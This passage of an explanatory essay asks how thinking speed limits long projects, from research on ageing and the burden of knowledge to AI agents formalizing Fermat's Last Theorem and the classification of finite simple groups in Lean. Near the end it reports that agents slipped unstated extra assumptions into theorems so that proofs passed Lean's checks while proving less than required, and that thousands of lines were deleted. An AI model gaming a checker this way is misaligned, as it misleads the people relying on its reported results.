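All this software gives people a lot of help. Koedinger says in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the students in the 2023 data were answering questions and getting immediate feedback. A doctoral student reading papers alone may not discover a misunderstanding for months, and nobody has shown that people learn at similar rates under those conditions.

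Human differences of 2.5 to 1 or 6 to 1 are small compared with the speed-ups people imagine for computers, but they can decide whether someone finishes a project that would take a normal person slightly longer than a career.

### When slow thinking causes mistakes

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse argued in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (1996) that slow thinking can make the result worse as well as delay it. He described two ways this happens and used them to explain why older adults do worse, on average, on tests of memory and reasoning.

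Salthouse's "limited time" mechanism applies when something outside the person sets the pace. Someone listening to a lecture in a foreign language may spend so long on the first half of a sentence that they miss the second half. The "simultaneity" mechanism applies even when there is no time limit. To multiply 47 by 36 in your head, you might work out that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and then that 47 × 6 is 282. If the second step takes too long, you may have forgotten the 1,410 by the time you need it, and being allowed another ten minutes doesn't help.

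In one test Salthouse describes, people saw a series such as 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 one number at a time and had to continue it. Young adults got 68.6% of the harder series right and older adults got 35.8%. The older adults spent much longer on the middle numbers, where the pattern starts to appear, and Salthouse suggests that they may have forgotten the early ones by then. In other memory experiments, older and younger adults forgot at very similar rates, so Salthouse attributes the problem to slower processing. This is the editor's situation on a scale of seconds, since the older adults forget at the same rate but work more slowly.

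The main evidence comes from 44 comparisons in which age accounted for an average of 16.2% of the variation in people's scores on cognitive tests. After Salthouse adjusted for how fast people did very simple tasks, such as marking pairs of letter strings as the same or different, age accounted for only 3.6%, a reduction of nearly 78%. The reduction also appeared in tests without a time limit. In one self-paced reasoning test, age accounted for 14.9% of the variation in accuracy before the adjustment and 1.5% after it.

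These figures show that speed and accuracy decline together, but they are weaker evidence that one causes the other. If ageing damages the brain in a way that separately makes people slower and more forgetful, adjusting for speed would still remove much of the age effect. Salthouse wrote that the ideal test would change people's processing speed experimentally, but he didn't think this was feasible.

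Levitt, Fugelsang and Crossley (2006), in *Processing Speed, Attentional Capacity, and Age-Related Memory Change*, tested a rival explanation, that older people have less attention to spare. They tested the speed and memory of 100 adults, aged 18 to 88, and had them do pairs of tasks at the same time. Once speed was accounted for, attention explained little more of the age differences in memory for stories, word pairs and pictures. It did help explain differences in working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. This limits Salthouse's theory but doesn't overturn it, because he never claimed that speed was the only cause.

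It is less clear how much the theory matters for projects that last decades. A researcher can write down intermediate results like the 1,410. Knowledge can also make up for slowness. When typists could see only one character ahead, older typists were slower, with a correlation of about 0.5 between age and the time between keystrokes. When they could see as much of the text as they liked, the correlation was close to zero. In computer models of slower processing, performance usually declined gradually instead of collapsing.

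Notes don't solve everything, because following a long proof or a complicated contract means keeping several parts in mind at once. A reader who goes back to page 3 to understand page 40 may lose track of page 39. Someone who reads half as fast might therefore need more than twice as long.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of inventors has more to learn than the last, because earlier inventors keep adding to what there is to know. Jones tested this in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), using US patents from 1975 to 1999. The patents don't give inventors' ages, so he found the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors on a public website.

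Among inventors who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors also became more specialized. The chance that a solo inventor would switch fields for their next patent fell by about 6% per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age result is less certain than the other two because the inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample.

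People in difficult fields start inventing at about the same age as people in easier ones. In 31 of 36 areas of technology, the average age at first invention was about 29, and it was nearly the same for nuclear technology as for furniture. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. People in fields with more to learn seem to learn a smaller part of the field and work with more colleagues, rather than study for longer.

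Jones explains this with a model in which the knowledge behind a type of product forms a circle. The amount of knowledge in the circle is *D*, and an inventor learns a share *b* of it, at a cost of

(b × D)^ε

where ε is a positive number. If *D* doubles, an inventor who halves *b* pays the same as before. An invention requires the whole circle, so a team needs 1/*b* people, rounded up. Someone who knows a third of what goes into a new drug needs two colleagues who know the rest.

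In Jones's model, people avoid fields that are crowded or hard to learn until all fields pay equally well. The same amount of education is then worth getting in each, so people in the harder fields specialize more narrowly. More specialized inventors each have fewer good ideas. Jones uses this to explain why productivity didn't grow faster in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose enormously. The growth figures can't confirm this explanation, because they would look much the same if the easy ideas were running out.

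Other data show careers starting later. *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* cites a finding that future Nobel laureates were about ten years older when they did their prize-winning work at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. According to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, the average age at which US researchers with PhDs got their first grant from the National Institutes of Health rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. This rise of about 2.2 years per decade is more than three times the rise among inventors. Some of this increase probably comes from longer waits for jobs and funding, which learning faster would not directly shorten.

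### When training fills most of a career

If the age at which the average inventor starts kept rising by 0.66 years per decade, it would take nearly six centuries to reach retirement age. Training is more likely to fill a career when a project needs one person to know a great deal and that person cannot get by with learning a smaller part.

Suppose a historian wants to write about how stories spread along the Silk Road, and has to read eight languages well enough to notice when a tale in one borrows from a tale in another. Each language takes 4 years to learn and each book takes 15 years to write. The historian starts at 22 and retires at 67. (These numbers are invented, and assume that the work is all thinking and that the historian forgets nothing.)

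| Speed-up | Age when training ends | Books finished by 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 51 | 1 |
| 2 | 38 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 9 |

At normal speed, the historian is ready at 54 and needs to work until 69. A 5% speed-up is enough to finish one book. Going from twice normal speed to four times triples the number of books, because the historian pays for the training only once. If training takes *A* years at normal speed, each book takes *B*, and the career lasts *H*, the number of books is

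(sH − A) / B

rounded down. When *A* is close to *H*, a small increase in *s* makes a large difference. When *A* is small, doubling the speed roughly doubles the number of books, and no one would say that speed had decided whether the historian succeeded.

The example probably slightly overstates the benefit of speed, because a historian who thinks four times as fast still has to travel to archives and practise speaking with people who talk at the usual pace. But eight languages learned over 32 years would fade if the historian didn't keep using them, which makes slow learning worse than the table suggests.

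### Dividing up the learning

The obvious reply is that the historian should find some colleagues. Eight people could learn one language each and be ready in 4 years.

People can often work with a specialist instead of learning the specialist's field themselves. Jones describes how Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to an account that Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who could. Hoff had to find Faggin, but he didn't have to spend years learning chip design.

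Recent evidence fits Jones's account fairly well. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) studied 47,959 articles in six fields and estimated that teams grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2022, while the topics of individual papers became slightly narrower. Experience in a paper's own subfield was associated with more citations, but experience across a broad range of topics made little difference.

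However, Nee and colleagues did not find that established scientists were working on a narrower range of topics. The range in these scientists' recent work rose slightly between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022, by an amount that could be chance. Teams may have grown for other reasons, such as bigger datasets or more expensive equipment. The measure may also miss narrowing, because a specialist who joins many teams will have papers on many topics. Jones worried about the same problem with patents, so his figure for specialization covers only people who invented alone.

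Jones's model leaves out the cost of running a team. Suppose each historian has to spend 5% of their time keeping up with each colleague. In a team of eight, everyone loses 35% of their time, so the team does as much as 5.2 people working without interruption. A team of eleven does as much as 5.5, a team of fifteen does as much as 4.5, and a team of twenty-one gets nothing done. Real teams reduce this loss by having managers and by not telling everyone everything, but *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential (2025)* notes that larger teams can still have trouble coordinating and get diminishing returns.

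Even with these losses, the eight historians would finish the book in about 7 years, whereas one historian at normal speed would never finish it. For most projects too big for one person to learn, a team is probably the better solution, and it is already possible. But like a team of dictionary editors, it would fail if one person had to know both halves of a connection, such as a half-remembered Persian story and the Chinese text that borrows from it.

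Dividing a field among specialists doesn't remove the need to learn quickly, because they still have to keep up with one another. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) presents mathematical models in which researchers split their time between producing new knowledge and absorbing what others have produced. In these models, as the community grows, each extra researcher adds less, and everyone should spend more of their time absorbing other people's work.

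### Whether AI shortens training

AI could help people learn faster by giving them better practice. Beauchesne and colleagues studied an app in which language models turn a student's own documents into exercises. Students needed a median of 7.2 attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a skill, compared with 6.5 for expert-designed courses. The AI did not reduce the number of attempts, but it may have saved time because a student can get exercises on any set of notes without waiting for a teacher to write them.

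The study had no comparison group using ordinary materials, and its figures come from answers given during practice. A student who reaches 80% in practice may have forgotten much of the material by the exam. AI could also weaken people's skills if it does the exercises for them. In Carroll's terms, a student who spends an hour copying an AI's answers spends very little of that hour learning.

There is little sign yet that AI has changed what scientists know. Nee and colleagues found no consistent break in their trends after 2022, and recent changes were not clearly different in the subfields that already used AI the most. Scientists' recent work covered a somewhat broader range of topics in 2023–2025, but when the comparison used a fixed number of papers per person, the increase was smaller and could have been chance. A large effect so soon would be surprising, because someone who started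 a doctorate in 2023 had barely begun to publish by 2025.

AI might help more by removing the need for some of the training. If the historian trusted machine translation for four of the eight languages, training would take 16 years instead of 32, and the historian would finish the first book at 53 even without a speed-up. But the historian could not check the translations from those four languages, and might miss a borrowed story because the software had replaced an odd phrase with an ordinary one.

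## Fermat's Last Theorem: a multi-year checking project done in eleven days

In August 2026, AI agents finished a computer check of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Mathematicians had expected the project to take years. Around 1637, the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Nobody proved it for more than 350 years.

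Checking the proof by hand was slow too. As Anthropic recounts, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and about two months later a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year trying to close it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and nearly gave up. He published a correct proof in 1995.

### What formalization involves

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. A textbook might say that the sum of two even numbers is obviously even, but a formal proof has to show that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number. Mathematicians write these proofs in a programming language such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from something already proved.

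Wiles's published proof is 129 pages long, but it relies on earlier papers, which rely on others. In an April 2026 talk, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, estimated the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026) also noted that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, had taken 8.5 years to write and still lacked many of the objects in those pages.

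Nearly all of this work is thinking, and the main wait, for the computer, is short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a complete check of the finished proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, so Amdahl's law hardly limits the speedup from faster thinking. Anyone who wants their work in Mathlib also has to wait for reviewers. Mathlib's definition of a Riemannian manifold, a kind of curved space, took many months of thought, experiment and review.

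### The plan to do it by hand

Buzzard had been talking about formalizing the proof in Lean since 2017. In 2024 he began a five-year project with £1 million from the EPSRC, a British research funder. His 2023 proposal promised only to show in Lean that the theorem follows from results already known in the 1980s, which he would take on trust. At the time, a typical formalization covered at most a few hundred pages. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, he and Taylor planned nearly the whole route, which is a modern variant of the original argument.

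Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with others on a proof that a certain space of functions is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he wanted the objects in the proof to be in Mathlib. Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption* reports that the team finished the proof in January 2026, and that the effort made Buzzard doubt whether they would finish the whole project in five years. By then just over 60 people had contributed code. In April he was confident of reaching the 1980s results by 2029, but said he "cannot really see a path" to formalizing everything by then.

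Buzzard didn't expect AI to help much soon. AI systems had recently formalized some impressive proofs, but he pointed out that their definitions were simple or already in Mathlib. When he asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his own project needed, the first two attempts were wrong and the third was nearly right. By then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. He challenged anyone more optimistic to formalize Mazur's theorem, a 150-page result from 1977 that every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses.

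Buzzard also thought that people could formalize almost any known mathematics by hand, given enough time. If he was right, working slowly would only have delayed the full proof, provided someone kept paying after 2029. But it seemed out of reach within the five years of the grant.

A completed project gives a better idea of the human pace. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges in a supermarket (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with extensive computer calculation. The referees couldn't check every step, and a journal published the full proof in 2006 without their complete certification.

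Hales announced a project to formalize it, called Flyspeck, in January 2003. Major work on the written part of the proof began in 2008, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reported that the project was complete. Flyspeck took about twelve years from the announcement, or seven from the start of the main work. The report has 22 authors. The hardest calculation takes about 5,000 processor hours to check, which is seven months on one processor but about two days on a hundred. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors in the proof and at least one significant one.

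### Eleven days in August

Anthropic started its run in the early hours of 7 August 2026. Dozens of agents, all copies of its model Claude, worked in parallel, writing theorem statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but contributed no other mathematics.

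The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the fifth day they proved the part of Mazur's theorem they needed, about four months after Buzzard had set it as a challenge. At 10 p.m. on 17 August they proved the last open statement, which completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, and the agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce it.

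The team rechecked everything over the next two days, and two independent checking programs accepted the result. Buzzard compiled the code himself and confirmed it in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post subtitled "Anthropic has beaten me to it". He noted that mathematicians were already sure the theorem was true, so they learned essentially nothing new about it from the formalization. He was impressed that software could now formalize thousands of pages from start to finish.

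The agents were often wrong about how long their own work would take.

| Part of the proof | Agents' estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ribet's theorem | "months", on day 4 | finished on day 11 |
| Rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem | "1–3 weeks", on the morning of day 5 | finished that evening |
| One step of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem | "weeks", at noon on day 10 | finished in 2 hours 16 minutes |

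The agents may have based their estimates on how long such work takes people. The third step also went quickly because an agent found that one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they may overrepresent pleasant surprises. In one excerpt, though, an agent underestimated the work, expecting a lemma to take days until another agent noticed that the lemma's proof relied on Ribet's theorem.

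Estimates like these matter when deciding whether to start a project. An agent that expected a theorem to take months, but had a budget for two weeks, might reasonably have decided not to attempt it.

### How much of this was speed

Five years is 1,826 days, so eleven days is about 166 times faster. Buzzard's five years were meant to cover only part of the proof, which would make the true difference larger, but his project also had to produce reusable code and a document to help people explore the modern proof, which would make it smaller.

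Six billion tokens in eleven days is about 6,300 a second. Anthropic describes the internal model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which writes about 62 tokens a second. At that speed, it would take about a hundred copies writing without pause to produce the total. The run used "dozens" of agents, so the internal model may have been faster, or some agents may have produced several streams of text at once.

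A single copy writing 62 tokens a second would need a little over three years to write six billion tokens, so by this estimate, working in parallel made the project about a hundred times faster. The estimate is rough because a lone agent would have avoided some duplicated work but would have had to keep track of everything itself.

Quality probably mattered a great deal too. In April an AI struggled to define one of the objects in Buzzard's project, and in August the agents built many objects of similar difficulty. Models didn't write much faster in August than in April. The later models could evidently do work that earlier ones couldn't, although Buzzard's test was a single example and used a different model and method.

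### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose members built the platform that solved this problem, says the agents also duplicated work.

The platform is called Prove2Me. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why many agents don't work well together when filling in the missing parts of one large set of files. When one agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recheck everything that depends on it, and agents editing the same files interfere with each other. Earlier projects had a person or a coordinating agent approve each change, but with many agents the approvals became a bottleneck.

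Prove2Me keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof and uses a dependency graph to record which theorems rely on which others. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. One agent can prove this before anyone has proved B or C, while two other agents work on B and C. Once all three succeed, the platform marks A as proved. Nobody can change a statement after posting it, so nobody can break the proof of A by altering B.

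The proof already existed on paper, so the agents could write down many of its intermediate steps in advance and work on later ones before finishing earlier ones. As a result, only a short chain of steps had to be done in order. AI systems now also look for new proofs, but anyone doing that usually can't list the steps beforehand.

The graph also meant that an agent didn't have to remember the whole project, because the agent could look up which statements were still open and search plain-language descriptions of those already proved.

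Mistakes were a smaller danger than in the invented dictionary, where one misunderstanding could ruin every later entry. Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, but it can't check whether a statement matches what its author meant, and agents could waste days trying to prove something false. So they usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

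It isn't clear how much the platform contributed to the success. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the two attempts as using the same model with and without Prove2Me. Anthropic says only that the effort succeeded after the switch to Prove2Me. The second attempt also had a head start, since about 7% of the final proof (excluding automatically generated code) came from earlier failed attempts.

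One group used 30,000 agents to formalize a textbook in a week, producing 130,000 lines of code at a cost of about $100,000. Later, on Prove2Me, six agents produced 151,000 lines for another textbook in 13 days, using two people's ordinary subscriptions. Chen and colleagues caution that the six agents also ran on newer models and worked on a different book, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a better way of organizing the work.

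### What makes the comparison uneven

The eleven-day project relied partly on years of earlier work by people. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of some cases of the theorem. Their main argument works only when the exponent is a prime of at least 17, and the earlier formalization already covered the smaller primes. They also followed Buzzard's published plan for the first step.

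The result is also less useful than what Buzzard's team is writing. It proves several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, while Mathlib's maintainers want general versions. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and more than 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit. The published code has no comments. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, about a fifth of the files needed individual repairs.

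Even a tidier version would have had to wait for review at Mathlib, which had over 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026. The Next Web reports that Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI. For code meant for the library, the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to reviewing them, so faster agents could make the queue longer.

The costs are also hard to compare. The Next Web calculates that six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at Claude Fable 5.1's list price. That figure excludes the text the agents read, and Anthropic's own costs would be different.

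### When to wait for faster tools

In his April talk, Buzzard joked that he could take a cruise around the world with the grant money, come back in 2028, and formalize the whole theorem in a week with whatever tools existed by then. The tools were in fact ready four months after the talk. If tools are improving quickly, a slow worker may finish sooner by delaying the start.

Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers (1999) worked out when this is true for computers. Their partly humorous paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, which they say took two days to write, assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. It also assumes that a researcher buys one computer and uses it until the job is done.

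Suppose a job would take *N* months on today's computer, and the researcher waits *w* months before buying one. The new computer will be 2^(w/18) times as fast, so the job will be finished after

T = w + N × 2^(−w/18)

months. Waiting a little longer adds to the first term and shrinks the second. At the beginning, each month of waiting shortens the calculation by N × (ln 2)/18 months, which is about N/26. This is more than the month it costs only if *N* is greater than 26. A job that would take less than about 26 months should therefore start now.

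For a longer job, the researcher should wait until computers are fast enough to do it in 26 months, because after that another month of waiting saves less than a month of computing. The best waiting time is

w = 26 × ln(N/26)

and the job is finished 26 months later.

| Length of job on today's computer | Best time to wait | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 24 months |
| 4 years | 16 months | 42 months |
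| 10 years | 40 months | 66 months |
| 30 years | 68 months | 94 months |
| 100 years | 100 months | 126 months |

The four-year job finishes only six months sooner, but the hundred-year job takes little more than ten years. A researcher who retires in 20 years could never finish the hundred-year job by starting today on a single computer, but could finish it by waiting.

Computers could become outdated quickly at the time. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes one built from many processors to study the interiors of stars. Within about three years, processor speeds had quadrupled, as the rule would predict, and a machine with only 16 processors could have done the same work.

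The rule depends on computing power continuing to improve. *Simulations* (2012) warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computing power took 36 months to double instead of 18, a researcher who waited 40 months to start the ten-year job would finish after about 96 months, still sooner than the 120 months it would take without waiting. If computing power stopped improving altogether, the wait would be wasted and the researcher would finish after 160 months.

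The rule also assumes that nobody can change computers partway through. If the researcher could freely move the work to each new machine, it would be best to start the ten-year job immediately, and it would finish in about 45 months. This is closer to how people use AI, since a subscriber usually gets each new model without restarting the project. The adapted files from Buzzard's project show that work done with old tools can still be useful with new ones.

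The rule gives a wait of about 22 months for a five-year project like Buzzard's. Counted from October 2024, when his funding began, the wait would have ended in August 2026, the month of Anthropic's run. This is a coincidence, because the rule would then have predicted another 26 months of work, and the run took eleven days. Formalization sped up suddenly during those 22 months, rather than steadily, once models could handle difficult definitions. Buzzard, who knew the subject as well as anyone, didn't foresee this four months ahead.

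The formula leaves out the harm that waiting can do. The grant could end, or the people who understand the problem could retire. If the dictionary editor knew 20,000 words and forgot 5% a year, only about 17,000 would be left after 40 months off.

### If everyone waits

Gottbrath and colleagues were relieved to find that short jobs should start at once, because if waiting were always better, nobody would get anything done. But their formula describes one researcher whose decision has no effect on how fast computers improve. If every researcher with a long job stopped buying computers, manufacturers would have less money and less reason to develop better ones. In the extreme case, computers wouldn't improve at all, and everyone would have done better to start right away.

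If all mathematicians had stopped work in 2017 to wait for better tools, Mathlib would be far smaller, and the agents would have had neither the 106 files nor Buzzard's plan for the first step. Models would also have had much less Lean code to learn from. The agents might still have succeeded, but probably not in eleven days. Waiting can be the best choice for one person, who benefits from the work others do in the meantime, but it is bad for the field if everyone waits.

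Some work is therefore worth doing early even when faster tools are coming, especially if those tools can build on it. Definitions and general theorems in a shared library are good examples, since people and agents can both use them in later projects. Buzzard is still adding both to Mathlib.

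## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof that may outlive its experts

In 2015, perhaps only four living people understood the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the youngest of them was 66. The classification is one of the central theorems of modern algebra, and its proof is probably the longest in mathematics. Since the early 1980s, a few specialists have been rewriting the proof so that others can learn it after these specialists die.

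### What the theorem classifies

A group is a collection of moves that you can combine and undo. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each has a reverse. Many groups break down into smaller ones, as numbers break down into primes. The cube's rotations break down into groups of sizes 2, 2, 2 and 3, which multiply to 24. A group that doesn't break down is called simple. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a simple group, even though 60 isn't prime.

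The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. All but 26 belong to infinite families: the cyclic groups of prime size (such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon), the alternating groups (certain reorderings of a set of objects), and sixteen families of "Lie type". The 26 exceptions are called the sporadic groups. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Much of the difficulty was in proving that the list was complete. Ronald Solomon, one of the four experts, told Thomas (*Rewriting the enormous theorem*, 2015) that a new finite simple group, unlike a new chemical element, would embarrass many mathematicians, because they claim to have proved that they know them all.

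The proof starts by assuming that the list is incomplete, as Testa explains in *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2026). It then considers the smallest missing group. Anything smaller inside that group must consist of known pieces, and the task is to show that the group itself was on the list after all. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson needed 255 pages just to prove that such a group, unless it is cyclic, contains an involution, a move that undoes itself when repeated, like a half-turn. Mathematicians then study the involution's centralizer, the set of moves that give the same result whether done before or after it. A great many centralizers are possible, and the arguments for one often don't carry over to the next. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, quote an estimate that the proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians.

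### Thirty years of work and a gap

According to Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995), Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University called the effort the "Thirty Years War" because most of the battles took place between 1950 and 1980. For much of that time nobody had an overall plan. Mathematicians kept discovering new simple groups, so they couldn't state the theorem precisely.

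In 1972 Gorenstein presented a 16-step plan that divided the problem into cases and identified the ones still open. Colleagues thought it was good but completely unrealistic. Four years later one of them, Jon Alperin, wrote in a letter that the ball game was over. The plan had let young mathematicians each work on a single case, much as the design of the atomic bomb gave thousands of engineers work to do. Remmert and Waldecker think the proof would have been possible without Gorenstein, but might have taken decades longer. The field could also replace the people it lost during those years, because it was growing and many contributors joined through their doctoral theses.

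Gorenstein declared the proof complete in the early 1980s, but it still had a gap. The "quasithin" case, which covers groups that are small by one measure of how the prime 2 interacts with odd primes, had been treated only in an unfinished, unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, more than twenty years after the announcement, with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another omitted case, which Koichiro Harada and Solomon resolved in 2008.

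Aschbacher, who repaired the proof, had been one of the main contributors to it in the 1970s. If nobody had noticed the gap for another thirty years, he would probably not have been available.

### Rewriting the proof

Gorenstein and Richard Lyons decided to write a second-generation proof, and Solomon joined them in 1982. They wanted to put the whole argument in one place, remove the duplications and cut it to 3,000 or 4,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992. The first volume of Gorenstein, Lyons and colleagues' *The classification of the finite simple groups* came out in 1994 and the sixth in 2005, but no more appeared for at least ten years after that.

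In 2015 Solomon expected the series to run to ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. The tenth volume, co-authored by a younger mathematician, Inna Capdeboscq, came out in 2023 but did not complete the series. In *The state of finite simple groups*, an online discussion among Lean users, Wu (2024) described the final volumes as near completion and put the series at about 5,000 pages. No eleventh volume seems to have appeared since.

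The rewriting has therefore taken at least 44 years. If all of that was thinking time, the team would have had to work more than 4.4 times as fast to finish before Gorenstein died. Retirement has done less harm than death, because mathematicians often keep working after they retire. Solomon left his university in about 2013 and kept working on the books.

### How a field loses its experts

In 2015 Smith worried that he and the other three might die, retire or forget their ideas before writing them down. Aschbacher and Lyons are now in their early eighties, and Solomon is in his late seventies.

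Few younger people have taken their place. Many young mathematicians regard the classification as finished and would rather prove something new, which is sensible when they need to find jobs. Capdeboscq, who was 44 in 2015, was one of the few who joined the rewriting.

Some of what the experts know is also missing from the articles. Nie and colleagues point out that authors often leave assumptions unstated and don't always say which earlier results they rely on. Two articles may use the same name for different objects. Someone who worked on the proof in the 1970s might clear up such a problem in an afternoon, whereas a newcomer might take months or never notice it.

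The yearly-risk formula, exp(−λT), gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose that from 2015 each of the four experts had an independent 8% risk per year of dying or stopping work, and that the rewriting needed another 20 years at normal speed. The assumed 8% is probably optimistic, because it gives each expert a 20% chance of still working 20 years later, at about 90.

| Speed-up | Years needed | Chance that one particular expert is still working | Chance that at least one of the four is | Chance that all four are |
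|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 45% | 91% | 4% |
| 10 | 2 | 85% | over 99.9% | 53% |

If the experts all know the same things, any one of them could finish, and the project is fairly safe even at normal speed. If each knows something essential that the others don't, the project needs all four, and their risks add up to 32% a year. The truth is presumably somewhere in between.

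In this example, sharing knowledge helps more than working faster. If all four are essential, doubling their speed only raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 4%. If they worked at normal speed but first taught one another everything they knew, the chance would rise to 59%, less the effect of the time spent teaching. Training younger people would help even more, because a 44-year-old is much less likely to die or retire within 20 years.

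### Twenty-four days in October

In the 2024 discussion, Buzzard said it would be "hopeless" for people to formalize the classification because the proof was so long. He suggested it as a challenge for AI, since the proof needs much less machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The pace of human formalization supports his view. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that fifteen people spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, whose proof is 255 pages long. At that pace, the same team would need between 235 and 350 years to formalize the whole classification. They would have sped up as their library grew, but probably not enough to finish within their lifetimes.

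Nie and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, used AI agents to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem and three other major results. Between January and August 2026, they worked through 1,037 pages of books and articles and produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean. At that rate, the full proof would take five to eight years. In September, team member Yuan Zhou told 韩 that a complete formalization was still a very long way off. Höhn (2026) worked on the easier half of the problem in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, building eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups without trying to prove the list complete.

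Less than eight weeks after Zhou's comment appeared, the AI company Axiom released a complete formalization. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents followed the first-generation proof. The agents therefore didn't have to wait for the rewriting.

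The work didn't go smoothly. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes how agents slipped extra assumptions into their theorems. This is like proving a lorry can cross a bridge by assuming the piers are strong enough. The proofs passed Lean's checks, but the project couldn't use them, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day but completed only one of the larger tasks. The work sped up after Axiom divided the remaining problems into smaller ones and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together.

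Axiom didn't start from nothing. About 1.2 million lines came from the Tsinghua project, and the agents also used Mathlib.

### Mistakes in the published proof

Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published one, besides many small errors. One was a lemma in the volumes by Aschbacher and Smith, which states that two quantities are equal. The agents found a group for which one of them is 1 when it should be 2. Changing the equation to an inequality fixed the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend another part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

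The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which classifies unbalanced groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines these groups using O(G), the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is a smaller group that can be used to break *G* down. *G* is unbalanced if it has an involution *t*, with centralizer C(t), for which O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

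Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family always leads to simple groups in the same family. The agents found a counterexample, in which the group PSL₂(49) leads to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. The theorem was still true, but it needed a different proof.

Axiom asked Lyons and Solomon for advice. The key idea came from a theory Solomon proposed in 1976, and the agents used it to construct and formalize a new result in group theory, which completed the proof.

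### If the last experts had gone first

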